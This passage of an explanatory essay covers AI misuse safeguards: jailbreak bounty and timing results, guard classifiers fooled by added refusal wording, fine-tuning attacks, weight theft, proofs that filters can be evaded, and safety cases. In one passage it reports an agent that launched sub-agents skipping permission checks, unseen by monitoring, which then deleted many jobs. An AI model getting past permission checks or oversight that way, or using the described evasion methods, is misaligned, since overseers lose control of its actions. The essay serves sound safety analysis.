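The cost saving is large and hard to dispute, but the security gain is less certain because the final design's failure rate is estimated from a single failure. At the original design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious failures in 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the bounties between some rounds.

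They report the 0.05% refusal rate, or one query in 2,000, as a big improvement on the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues measured. Most of that improvement came before the new designs, since the table's version of the original design already had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and found one serious failure, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions. No attack had done so against the design that pairs a low-compute classifier with a high-compute one either, until experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it with a lot of effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can miss weaknesses that a better-equipped attacker would find.

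### How long it takes an expert

The AI Security Institute has attacked the safeguards of several companies, so its results are a useful check on what developers report about their own. It compared two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the older system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known method. The newer system's safeguards took over 7 hours to defeat, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. Both attacks produced a universal jailbreak, and as of December 2025 the institute had found one for every system it had tested.

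The improvement is real but uneven. Xander Davies of the institute reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) that testers needed about 5 hours to get past the safeguards for one kind of biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He also reported that times for different providers' latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Companies have put most of their effort into biology, and filters are easier to build for subjects with few legitimate uses. Blocking every detailed question about making a pathogen more dangerous inconveniences relatively few people, but blocking every question about software flaws would stop programmers from doing their jobs.

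Smarter models have not been noticeably safer. Using results from a public competition, the institute found that a model's score on a hard science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. Resistance depended on how much work the developer had put into defences.

The differences persisted into 2026. In July, FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading hosted models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, whereas defeating those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. Because FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions, the results suggest that filtering can work, but the public is still at risk because attackers can choose a model with weaker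 safeguards. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard made up only of defences that some developers already run, so the weaker companies could meet it without inventing new ones.

A filter that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for its successor. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that these classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

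Anthropic has invested heavily in Claude's character, yet it held models back because the filters around them fell short of its standard, which suggests that it does not rely on character alone. Anthropic set that standard and judged for itself whether it had met it, so a competitor with weaker filters was free to release anyway.

### Is a filter any better understood?

Filters seem to avoid much of the difficulty of alignment. A filter has to make only one kind of judgment, often about one subject, whereas alignment training has to shape a model's response to anything people might ask. A filter can block a dangerous answer whether the model complied because of a jailbreak, a fault in training, or a cause nobody has anticipated. The provider can replace the filter without retraining the main model, and customers cannot change the filter's weights.

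But the classifiers are also language models, and developers fine-tune them on examples, as they do to train refusals. The written rules describe what the developer wants a classifier to learn, but do not guarantee that it learned this rather than something easier. This concern is separate from the theoretical limits on what any filter can catch.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found that some classifiers had learned something easier than assessing whether an answer is harmful. They examined a widely used training dataset of 21,286 answers to harmful requests. About half were refusals, all labelled harmless. Those labels are reasonable, since a plain refusal is harmless, but a classifier trained on such data can do well by treating an apologetic phrase as a sign of safety without assessing the rest of the answer.

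To test for this, the researchers added a refusal-like sentence to harmful answers, left everything else unchanged, and ran them through nine safeguard classifiers, also called guard models, from six families. The worst affected was WildGuard-7B, which was trained on that dataset. In one test, it caught 67.4% of the harmful answers before the change. Adding refusal wording at the start made it miss another 37.7% of the answers, leaving about 30% caught, while neutral sentences changed its verdict on only 0.7%. On another set of answers, adding refusal wording at the end made it miss another 59.4%.

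Five of the classifiers also report whether an answer is a refusal. In many cases their harm classification changed while they still correctly reported that the model had complied, so they were not simply misclassifying these answers as refusals. The shortcut also worked in the middle and at the end of an answer, whereas shallow alignment is concentrated in the first few words. Smaller classifiers were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family, which is a problem for providers because they have good reason to use small ones on every request.

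Better training data seems to prevent most of the problem. Two classifiers trained on a dataset with more varied safe answers, including explanations and offers of other help, missed 5.6% and 4.9% after refusal wording, hardly more than after neutral sentences. Feng and colleagues also repaired seven existing classifiers by finding and switching off the components behind the shortcut, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they examined. This reduced the average rate of added misses from 16.4% to 3.4% and barely changed performance on ordinary answers.

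Feng and colleagues did not test the filters that Anthropic or OpenAI use. Anthropic's 2025 method removes accidental refusals from its generated training data, which may avoid this shortcut. Still, the finding shows how a filter can fail for much the same reason as the model it guards, since both can learn to associate apologies with safety. More hopefully, researchers found the fault, traced it to the data and repaired it, in models whose narrow job is fairly easy to test.

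A probe is also less independent than a separate classifier, because it relies on the main model's internal activity. Cao and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can shift that activity enough to make a probe unreliable, so a provider that sells fine-tuning would need to recheck its probes on each customer's version. The AI Security Institute points out that if a separate classifier is less capable than the main model, an attacker could converse with the model in a language or code that the classifier does not understand.

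### Running the weights alone

None of this helps once somebody runs the model on their own computer. The provider's software sends each request and answer to a classifier and acts on the score, but downloading the model's weights does not include that software, and the user can ignore any classifier published with them. A probe uses the model's own activity, but it is no harder to leave out, because the model produces the same answer whether or not anybody calculates the probe's score.

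The slower safeguards also disappear once the weights are downloaded, because the developer has no account to ban and no record of failed attempts. The provider of a hosted model can often block a jailbreak after it is found, so an attacker may gain only temporary access from hours of work, whereas a weakness in downloaded weights is permanent. In the institute's tests, open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, according to Davies.

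A company that hosts an open-weight model can put filters around it. These filters protect against misuse by people who lack the skill or equipment to run the model themselves, but anyone else can download the same model or find a host with laxer rules.

The AI Security Institute sees strong filters on leading hosted models as valuable partly because they delay misuse. Other developers eventually reach the same ability at lower cost, and some publish their weights. Until then, defenders can fix vulnerable systems and governments can prepare. In 2026, the institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. If the gap keeps shrinking, even a perfect filter on the best hosted model will give defenders less and less time.

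## Control over who can change the weights

Every filter around a hosted model depends on the provider keeping the weights private. As long as they stay private, the provider decides whether customers may train the model, on what data, and under what checks. If someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, anyone with a copy can make those decisions for themselves.

### Selling fine-tuning

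Suppose an insurer wants a hosted model to answer questions about claims in the company's style, so it uploads 10,000 example conversations for training. The provider can screen the conversations, limit how much training changes the model, test the new version, repair its safety training, and then monitor how the insurer uses it.

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI rejects an uploaded dataset if too many of its examples violate the usage policies. A threshold is necessary because any screen makes mistakes. Suppose a screen flags 90% of harmful examples and 1% of harmless ones. A clean dataset of 10,000 examples then produces about 100 flags. If 500 of the examples are harmful, the total rises to about 545, which is easy to notice. If only 10 are harmful, the total is about 109, which is within the normal variation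 for clean datasets. Screening also cannot help when harmless data do the damage, as they did in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

Limits on the training itself can help in both cases. Qi and colleagues' constraint on the first few tokens, combined with smaller initial training steps, protected Llama-2 against both kinds of data, though the insurer's model might learn its task slightly less well. A provider can also limit which models customers can train. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the most capable base for its ordinary fine-tuned models was Claude Haiku 4.5, which was weak enough not to need the company's stricter protections. Versions for US national security work had a stronger base, but their users all hold security clearances.

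Each new version has to be tested, because even a change of random seed can affect how often a model complies with harmful requests. Finding a rare fault also takes many prompts. If a model complies with 1% of one kind of harmful request, a test with 100 such requests has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding nothing, and one with 300 has a 5% chance. Anthropic's report lists the alignment of its ordinary fine-tuned models as "not evaluated". That is defensible for a weak model used on a small scale, but would be much harder to defend for the company's best models.

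If a test finds a fault, the provider can retrain the model before the customer uses it. Huang and colleagues found that such repairs can be easy to reverse, but that matters less on a hosted service, where the customer must submit another dataset to train the model again.

The provider can then monitor the finished model, usually with safeguard classifiers, and this sometimes catches what screening missed. Davies and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Halawi and colleagues disguised harmful training data. An oversight model classed 91.1% of the disguised exchanges as "unclear", which should prompt a closer look. But Davies and colleagues showed that checks on individual training examples or answers are fundamentally limited, because a determined customer can cause harm using examples or answers that are each innocuous.

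Checking many items together might work better. Davies and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because training sets can be very large and a customer's traffic can include many unrelated, harmless exchanges. It also requires the provider to keep records. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's next risk report, says Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. The company says it caught several attacks using stolen customer credentials only because it compared many requests over time. Customers who had chosen a service that keeps no data would have to give that up.

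Providers can also lose track of their own exemptions. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking filters for biology were off for all the outside workers who rate its models' answers. This covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of what they would have flagged, which helps explain why nobody noticed for eleven months. The company later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

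### Keeping the weights from thieves

Someone who steals the weights avoids all of these checks. RAND, an American research organisation, argues in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that weights deserve special protection because they are the product of nearly everything a developer has spent on a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly took $78 million of computing, but a thief would pay only the cost of running the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens for such a model.

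Stealing the weights would also bypass restrictions that exist only in the provider's software. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is, but Fable 5 has broader filters and is on general release, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5's.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes level 1 as enough to stop amateurs and level 3 as meant to stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop attackers backed by governments. A developer at level 5 could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the most capable of these attackers.

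Model weights are easier to protect because they are so large. RAND notes that leading models take up terabytes, so a developer can watch for large transfers or slow them down. Copying out a 2-terabyte file takes under six hours at 100 megabytes per second but 23 days at 1 megabyte per second, which gives the security team much longer to notice. The developer can't cut the connection altogether, because the model's answers have to reach customers. But it can store the weights behind an interface that lets staff use the model without reading the file, since RAND found that most work on a model does not require full access to its weights.

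Anthropic says it limits outgoing data in this way. It also requires a second employee to approve access to the weights, allows only approved software on staff devices, and makes people with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. Anthropic designed these protections, called ASL-3, to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies. It did not design them to stop "sophisticated insiders" or governments that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. The February report defines sophisticated insiders as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Because this definition is based on access rather than skill, the insiders left out of scope are the people with the most direct route to the weights.

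In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that no leading developer could yet stop the attackers it had excluded. Outside assessments broadly agree. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report from December that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their practices, told the newspaper that this was well below what they would need against China. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Reuters could not verify the report and that Anthropic disputed how the newspaper had characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The exact level is therefore uncertain, but Anthropic has itself conceded that a capable government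 could probably get in.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends roughly level 4 for the whole industry once models can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. The company promises only to maintain or improve its own ASL-3 protections. It argues that if one developer paused alone to add stronger measures, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development. The argument has some merit, because an attacker who can steal an equally good model elsewhere loses little when one company improves its security. But it is weakest for whichever company has the best model, since a thief has no equally good alternative.

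Level 5 is further off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to specify its requirements. Its references include American government specifications for secure rooms, radio-shielded enclosures and equipment that leaks electromagnetic signals, which indicate the kind of building work involved. Anthropic had started two long-shot security research projects by April 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. Rosen thinks stronger security would require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks and restrict what employees can see, and both could slow the development of new models.

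An intruder might also modify the weights in place. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts malicious modification of a model's weights as a critical safety incident, alongside theft. Modification could be worse than theft in one respect, because every customer would then be using the altered model. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, companies be able to stop even malicious insiders with the highest access, up to the chief executive, from causing catastrophic harm.

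By then the insiders will include AI agents, and controls on them are still uneven. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, so the company found out from the deletions.

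A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without touching its weights, by training another model on its answers. To make this less useful, Anthropic gives customers summaries of its models' reasoning, and for Fable 5 a smaller model also paraphrases some of the text between an agent's actions. Models the company trained on the altered text improved clearly less at programming and hacking than they would have with the original text, though results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

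When a provider closes one route, the others become more attractive to attackers. Anthropic expects tighter customer checks and defences against copying to increase the incentive to steal weights. That incentive falls as open-weight models catch up, so strong security, like strong filters, mostly delays misuse. For example, once the open-weight K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 at hacking, a hacker had much less to gain from stealing Mythos 5.

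### Sending weights out under lock

Some customers need a model on their own premises, and developers already place weights on computers they don't own. Anthropic serves Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff maintain the machines. Several technical proposals would let developers keep some control over weights stored on other people's computers.

Confidential computing uses a processor with a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form. The processor signs a statement identifying the software running in the protected area, and the developer checks the signature against the chip maker's records. If the software is on an approved list, the developer releases the key, and the processor decrypts the weights only inside the protected area. The approved software could include a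 safeguard classifier and leave out any means of fine-tuning. The developer could then keep the classifier attached to the weights on a user's machine, which is impossible when the user has an ordinary copy.

The developer has to trust the chip maker, the chip's design, and every line of the approved software. Chip makers sell such processors, including ones for AI, and cloud companies rent them out, mainly to reassure customers that nobody else can read their data. Protecting a model from the machine's owner is harder, because the owner can open the case and take as long as they like. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such protected areas.

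Casper and colleagues discuss hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure machines. The hardware certifies that the model may run on it, and a copy moved to another computer should not work. This stops casual copying, but it limits modification only if the owner can't read the weights while the model is running, so in practice it also needs something like confidential computing. Casper and colleagues note that the specialised equipment may be too expensive for smaller developers. They are unsure whether locking would be useful at all, and think it could help only in niche applications.

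Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware, because the computer works on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying the encrypted numbers gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. The encrypted form of 8 is also 17, so the computer has multiplied 2 by 4 without decrypting either number or the result.

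A developer could publish an encrypted model and keep the ability to encrypt requests. Users would run the model on their own machines but would have to send each request to the developer first, and the developer could refuse. The scheme would rely mostly on trust in mathematics. The obstacle is scale. Casper and colleagues report that existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, so a model with 120 billion is more than a thousand times too large.

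Developers could also split a model, giving users some of its layers and keeping the rest on a server. The model is useless without the server, so the developer can cut off anyone who misuses it. But the two parts have to communicate for every token. If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, an answer of 500 tokens takes 25 seconds longer. Attackers can also try to reconstruct the hidden layers from their inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues report that this is easy when the hidden part is small, and that nobody knows how much harder it becomes when more of a large model is hidden. Most research on splitting has had other aims, such as running large models on small devices.

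One skilled person who extracts the complete weights can publish an unlocked copy for everyone else. All of these locks except homomorphic encryption have this weakness, as does tamper-resistant training.

### Publishing in stages

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can delay this irreversible step. It might first offer the model to selected testers, then as a hosted service, then let users fine-tune it, and publish the weights only if no serious fault has appeared. Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault that only wide use would reveal, and six months of hosted use reveals 80% of these faults. Staged publication would then reduce the share of models published with such a fault from 10% to 2%.

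The stages need to resemble what comes afterwards. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using a fine-tuning service as a trial would typically not want to restrict the training data, because it needs to see realistic misuse while it can still respond. The provider of a permanent service would want to restrict that data. Even a good trial cannot reveal an attack invented after publication.

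Control of the weights let OpenAI withdraw its April 2025 update to GPT-4o from every customer, though it did not prevent the update's faults, which OpenAI itself had introduced. The company cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because people who download the model keep their own copies of the weights. At a rate of three million downloads a month, people would have downloaded it about 700,000 times before a similar fault came to light a week after release.

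A developer can still do a little after publishing a model. The UK AI Security Institute suggests halting downloads, which slows the spread, and releasing a safer replacement so that the old version becomes obsolete sooner. Researchers are also developing hidden marks in the weights and tests of whether one model descends from another, both of which could help trace altered copies. The institute compares these to fingerprints, which are useful even though people can avoid leaving them with some effort. Most ordinary users will probably switch to a better replacement, but somebody who wants the old model because of its flaw will not.

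## What tests and proofs can show when the mechanism is unclear

Before a developer publishes a model's weights or sells access to the model, it has to decide whether the safeguards will hold, with little evidence besides test results. People rely on many things they can't explain, so the lack of an explanation doesn't by itself justify the critics' conclusion that nobody should trust these safeguards. But AI safeguards have a long record of passing tests and then failing, and several proofs show limits on what certain kinds of safeguard can do.

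### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 prompts at random from a collection of known jailbreaks, and none of them works. If the true success rate were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no successes would be only 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the rate is probably lower. But this calculation applies only to prompts from that collection. An attacker who writes a new prompt that works can reuse it and succeed close to 100% of the time, even if the success rate for the collection is close to zero.

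Small changes to a picture can fool an image classifier. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine published defences against such changes and found that seven worked by disrupting the calculations that attack programs relied on. After the researchers adapted their attacks, six of the seven failed completely and the other failed partly. Qi and colleagues later suspected that TAR had a similar fault, since it seemed to protect a model mainly by making fine-tuning unstable.

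Defences for language models have fared no better. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) re-tested 12 of them. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions planted in an email or web page to make a model act against its user. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

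Adapted attacks often succeeded far more frequently than fixed ones. Two defences that added instructions to the prompt let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but over 95% of adapted ones. Against a model trained to ignore injected instructions, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adapted ones 96%. Circuit breaking, the method that O'Brien and colleagues combined with data filtering, failed against every harmful request in the test. Three of four separate detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

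People did even better than programs. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which over 500 participants collectively beat every defence they faced, often with little information about how it worked. In a selected set of cases, the participants as a group succeeded every time, while the best automated search succeeded in 69%. A developer who runs only automated attacks can therefore miss attacks that people would find.

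Training a model on a fixed set of past attacks did little to protect it from new ones. Image classifiers gained meaningful robustness from training that generated new attacks against the model as it learned, but only against the kinds of attack included. PATCHER's results for tampering look similar, with strong protection against attacks like those used in training and little against very different ones.

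Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. Their automated attacks on detectors also received the detector's confidence score, which a hosted service would normally hide. The 12 defences did not include the classifiers that Anthropic runs around Claude. The study is therefore strong evidence that published success rates are misleading, but it shows little about how much effort it now takes to break the best hosted systems. Nasr and colleagues also accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers.

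Better testing helps. TamperBench, for example, searches over attack settings when it tests defences against tampering. But no amount of testing can prove a defence robust, because testers can only report that the attacks they tried failed.

### Why rare behaviour can still be prompted

Proofs could in principle do what tests can't, because they cover every attack of a given kind. Most of the proofs about alignment are discouraging. The best known comes from *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), which treats a model as a mixture of two imaginary models, one well behaved and one badly behaved. If *α* is the weight of the badly behaved component, the probability of any text is

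*P* = *α* × *P*bad + (1 − *α*) × *P*good.

A prompt changes the weights. If the badly behaved component would be more likely than the other to produce the text in the prompt, the prompt is evidence that this component is at work, and Bayes' rule gives its new weight as

*α*′ = *α* *P*bad(*q*) / ( *α* *P*bad(*q*) + (1 − *α*) *P*good(*q*) ),

where *q* is the prompt. Suppose alignment training has cut *α* to one in a million, and each sentence of a prompt is four times as likely under the bad component. After ten sentences the likelihoods differ by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about 1.05 million, and the bad component's weight is 51%. After 15 sentences it is 99.9%.

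If further training made *α* a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about five more sentences, because 4⁵ is 1,024. The prompt length required grows with the logarithm of 1/*α*. The paper concludes that training that weakens a behaviour without removing it does not make a model safe against hostile prompts.

Ordinary training can't easily remove a behaviour altogether. One standard method rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving away from its earlier version. The ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / *τ*), where *τ* is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a harmful and a harmless answer start out equally likely, the harmless one gets 10 more points of reward, and *τ* is 1. The harmful answer ends up about 22,000 times less likely than the harmless one, but still possible. *Theoretical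 Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) examines how well any method could do with a given reward and starting model, which would help developers decide whether to keep looking for better training methods. However, its limits assume an ideal reward, which nobody has.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* reaches a similar conclusion informally. A sufficiently capable model can predict what a misaligned model would do, so it can act like one if prompted to, even when that is not its default. On this view, any model that understands bad behaviour well is also capable of it.

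Besides a non-zero *α*, the mixture proof requires that the bad component stay bad however long the text gets, and that each sentence provide some evidence for that component. A real network has no such component inside it, and training might make the assumption less accurate. The proof needs bad behaviour to continue after a bad start, and Qi and colleagues made that less likely by training Llama-2 to break off harmful answers. The proof also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not how long an attacker would need to find one, and a provider may notice the search.

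Under the theory, a prompt could in principle draw a correct technical answer from a model that has never read about the subject, because the model still gives that answer some tiny probability. But the probability may be so small that the prompt has to supply most of the information. O'Brien and colleagues found roughly this when they gave filtered models the relevant abstracts.

### What a filter can't settle

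A separate filter can block bad text even if nobody knows why the model produced it, but *LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that a filter that judges the meaning of a model's output can't always succeed. A model that follows instructions can express the same content in many forms, including some the filter can't interpret. Filtering is even harder when the output is a computer program, because no procedure can correctly predict what every possible program will do.

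This rules out a filter that is always right, but not a safe one that sometimes refuses harmless work. A provider can block every program that its filter can't assess, or run the program for a limited time and watch what it does. Providers can accept the extra refusals more easily in work on pathogens than in programming.

The paper's other, more practical argument is that a user can ask for several permissible pieces and combine them into something impermissible. Ransomware, for example, consists largely of functions that ordinary programs also use, so there is no good reason for a filter that checks one piece at a time to block any of them. Davies and colleagues found the same weakness in fine-tuning services, where each training example can be harmless.

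However, the attacker has to know how to divide the task and reassemble the answers, and anyone who can do that for a complicated weapon already has much of the expertise needed to build it. Account reviews may also catch the pattern of requests. The argument is strongest for an attacker who is already fairly skilled, or who can divide the task using a second model that has no safeguards.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a filter weaker than the model it guards can't always tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Cryptographers can design puzzles that take a known amount of computation to solve. Suppose a filter can run a million steps on each prompt and the model can run a billion. If a harmful request is hidden in a puzzle that takes 100 million steps, the model can solve the puzzle and read the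 request, but the filter can't. Some of these prompts are indistinguishable from harmless ones to any filter with limited computing power, so the provider can't simply block whatever looks like a puzzle. The paper finds similar barriers to filtering answers.

The paper concludes that developers can't get alignment by putting the intelligence in one system and the judgment in another. It proves that filters will fail for some models, but not that they fail for any particular chatbot. A model that has to solve the puzzle unaided may well make mistakes, though an agent that can run code would find it easier. Cunningham and colleagues found that disguising requests also made Claude worse at answering them.

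The proof also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internal activity. This assumption only partly applies to Anthropic's newest design, because its probe reads activity that the main model computes while answering. If the model has to work out what a hidden request means in order to answer it, the probe may be able to detect the result. Nobody has proved that it can, but the theory gives providers a reason to use filters that read the model's internal activity.

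None of these proofs addresses how long an attack takes, which matters even if every safeguard can eventually be broken. The AI Security Institute measures this by timing attacks. The proofs also don't apply to someone who has the model's weights, because they concern attackers who can only send prompts.

### Trusting what nobody can explain

People have often used technology safely before anyone understood it. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how they work. In both cases, people learned from long experience which conditions were safe, and they added a safety margin.

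One argument is that alignment needs no special theory. If a model has refused dangerous requests in millions of varied conversations, that is good evidence that it will refuse them in the next million. The argument is sound for accidental harm and ordinary users, because a developer can count failures without explaining the mechanism.

Antibiotics are a closer comparison for language models than anaesthetics are, because bacteria evolve, while nothing searches for the dose at which an anaesthetic fails. An antibiotic can pass every trial and stop working a few years later, even when we know how it kills bacteria. People who attack language models adapt faster than bacteria and can read the research papers.

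Ciphers are the best example for defenders of testing because, like AI refusals, they face intelligent attackers. Nobody has proved that the standard ciphers are unbreakable. People trust them because experts who know the whole design have tried publicly for years to break them and failed. So trust without proof is possible even when a system faces adversaries.

But ciphers have advantages that alignment lacks. Their designers chose every step, so the only doubt is whether a shortcut exists for breaking them. They also have a huge safety margin, because each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key and adds almost no work for the user. By that measure, the 40-fold rise in the time the AI Security Institute needed to defeat a leading system's safeguards equals between five and six bits, while a modern key has at least 128. Nasr and colleagues similarly distinguish defences that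 would take an infeasible amount of computation to break from those that can be broken in a few days on ordinary chips. The record of public attack is also worse for AI safeguards, since experts keep defeating them.

Some safeguards don't depend on what alignment training did. A developer can keep weights on a secured server, withhold network access from an agent, or ban an account whatever the model's values are, just as a bank can require two signatures on large payments without knowing why clerks steal. Data filtering is also partly independent of alignment training, because a model can't output facts it hasn't learned.

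These safeguards depend on simpler assumptions that are easier to check, but people don't always check them. Anthropic's biology filters were off for its outside raters for eleven months because of a setting, and a better theory of alignment wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Understanding how a safeguard works isn't enough to make it trustworthy. Rosati and colleagues knew exactly how SpecDef slows harmful training, and that understanding let them prove that an informed attacker can undo it. A good explanation gives a developer reason to expect that results will carry over from tested cases to untested ones. Without one, the evidence covers only the tested conditions and others much like them. That may be enough for a hosted model, but it is much less useful for published weights, because an attacker can create conditions that nobody tested.

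### Safety cases

Developers can explain why they trust a system by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early example for AI. It put the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would contribute to catastrophe through their own misaligned actions at "very low, but not fully negligible". A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, said this was the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

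Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for a similar conclusion through eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably stop much of the harm if such misalignment existed. To support the claim about hidden misalignment, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these models, and tests of the finished ones. Combining different kinds of evidence is sensible without a full explanation, because they are less likely to share one mistake.

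Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

In October, three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Material missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring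 was weaker than public evidence suggested.

An invented calculation shows why the reason for agreeing matters. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of serious hidden misalignment, a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The risk is

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005,

or one in 2,000. If the next model is as well aligned and as well guarded, but has a 50% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 0.025, or one in 40. The conclusion of the first safety case was correct, but a developer who took it as evidence of good alignment would be badly wrong about the second model.

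Models' capabilities are also becoming harder to bound. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before Anthropic released the model, and could not establish an upper limit on what it could do. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because its progress seemed to follow earlier trends. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from AI automating research had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

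Outside review can expose a weak argument even when the conclusion may be right. METR had earlier rejected the equivalent argument in Anthropic's February report, writing in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The October review was relatively lightweight by its own account and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Its three reviewers also accepted that Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, although it removed none. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too closely tied to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Those objections give more reason to doubt a favourable verdict than to doubt the criticisms, which METR had little social reason to exaggerate.

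These reviews mostly concern what a model might do of its own accord, but the same structure applies to misuse. A safety case for a hosted model can rest on refusals, filters, account reviews and limited capability. For published weights, it rests almost entirely on limited capability, as OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss did.

### Models that suspect a test

All the behavioural evidence in a safety case depends on the model acting the same way in tests as in use. This is increasingly doubtful because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

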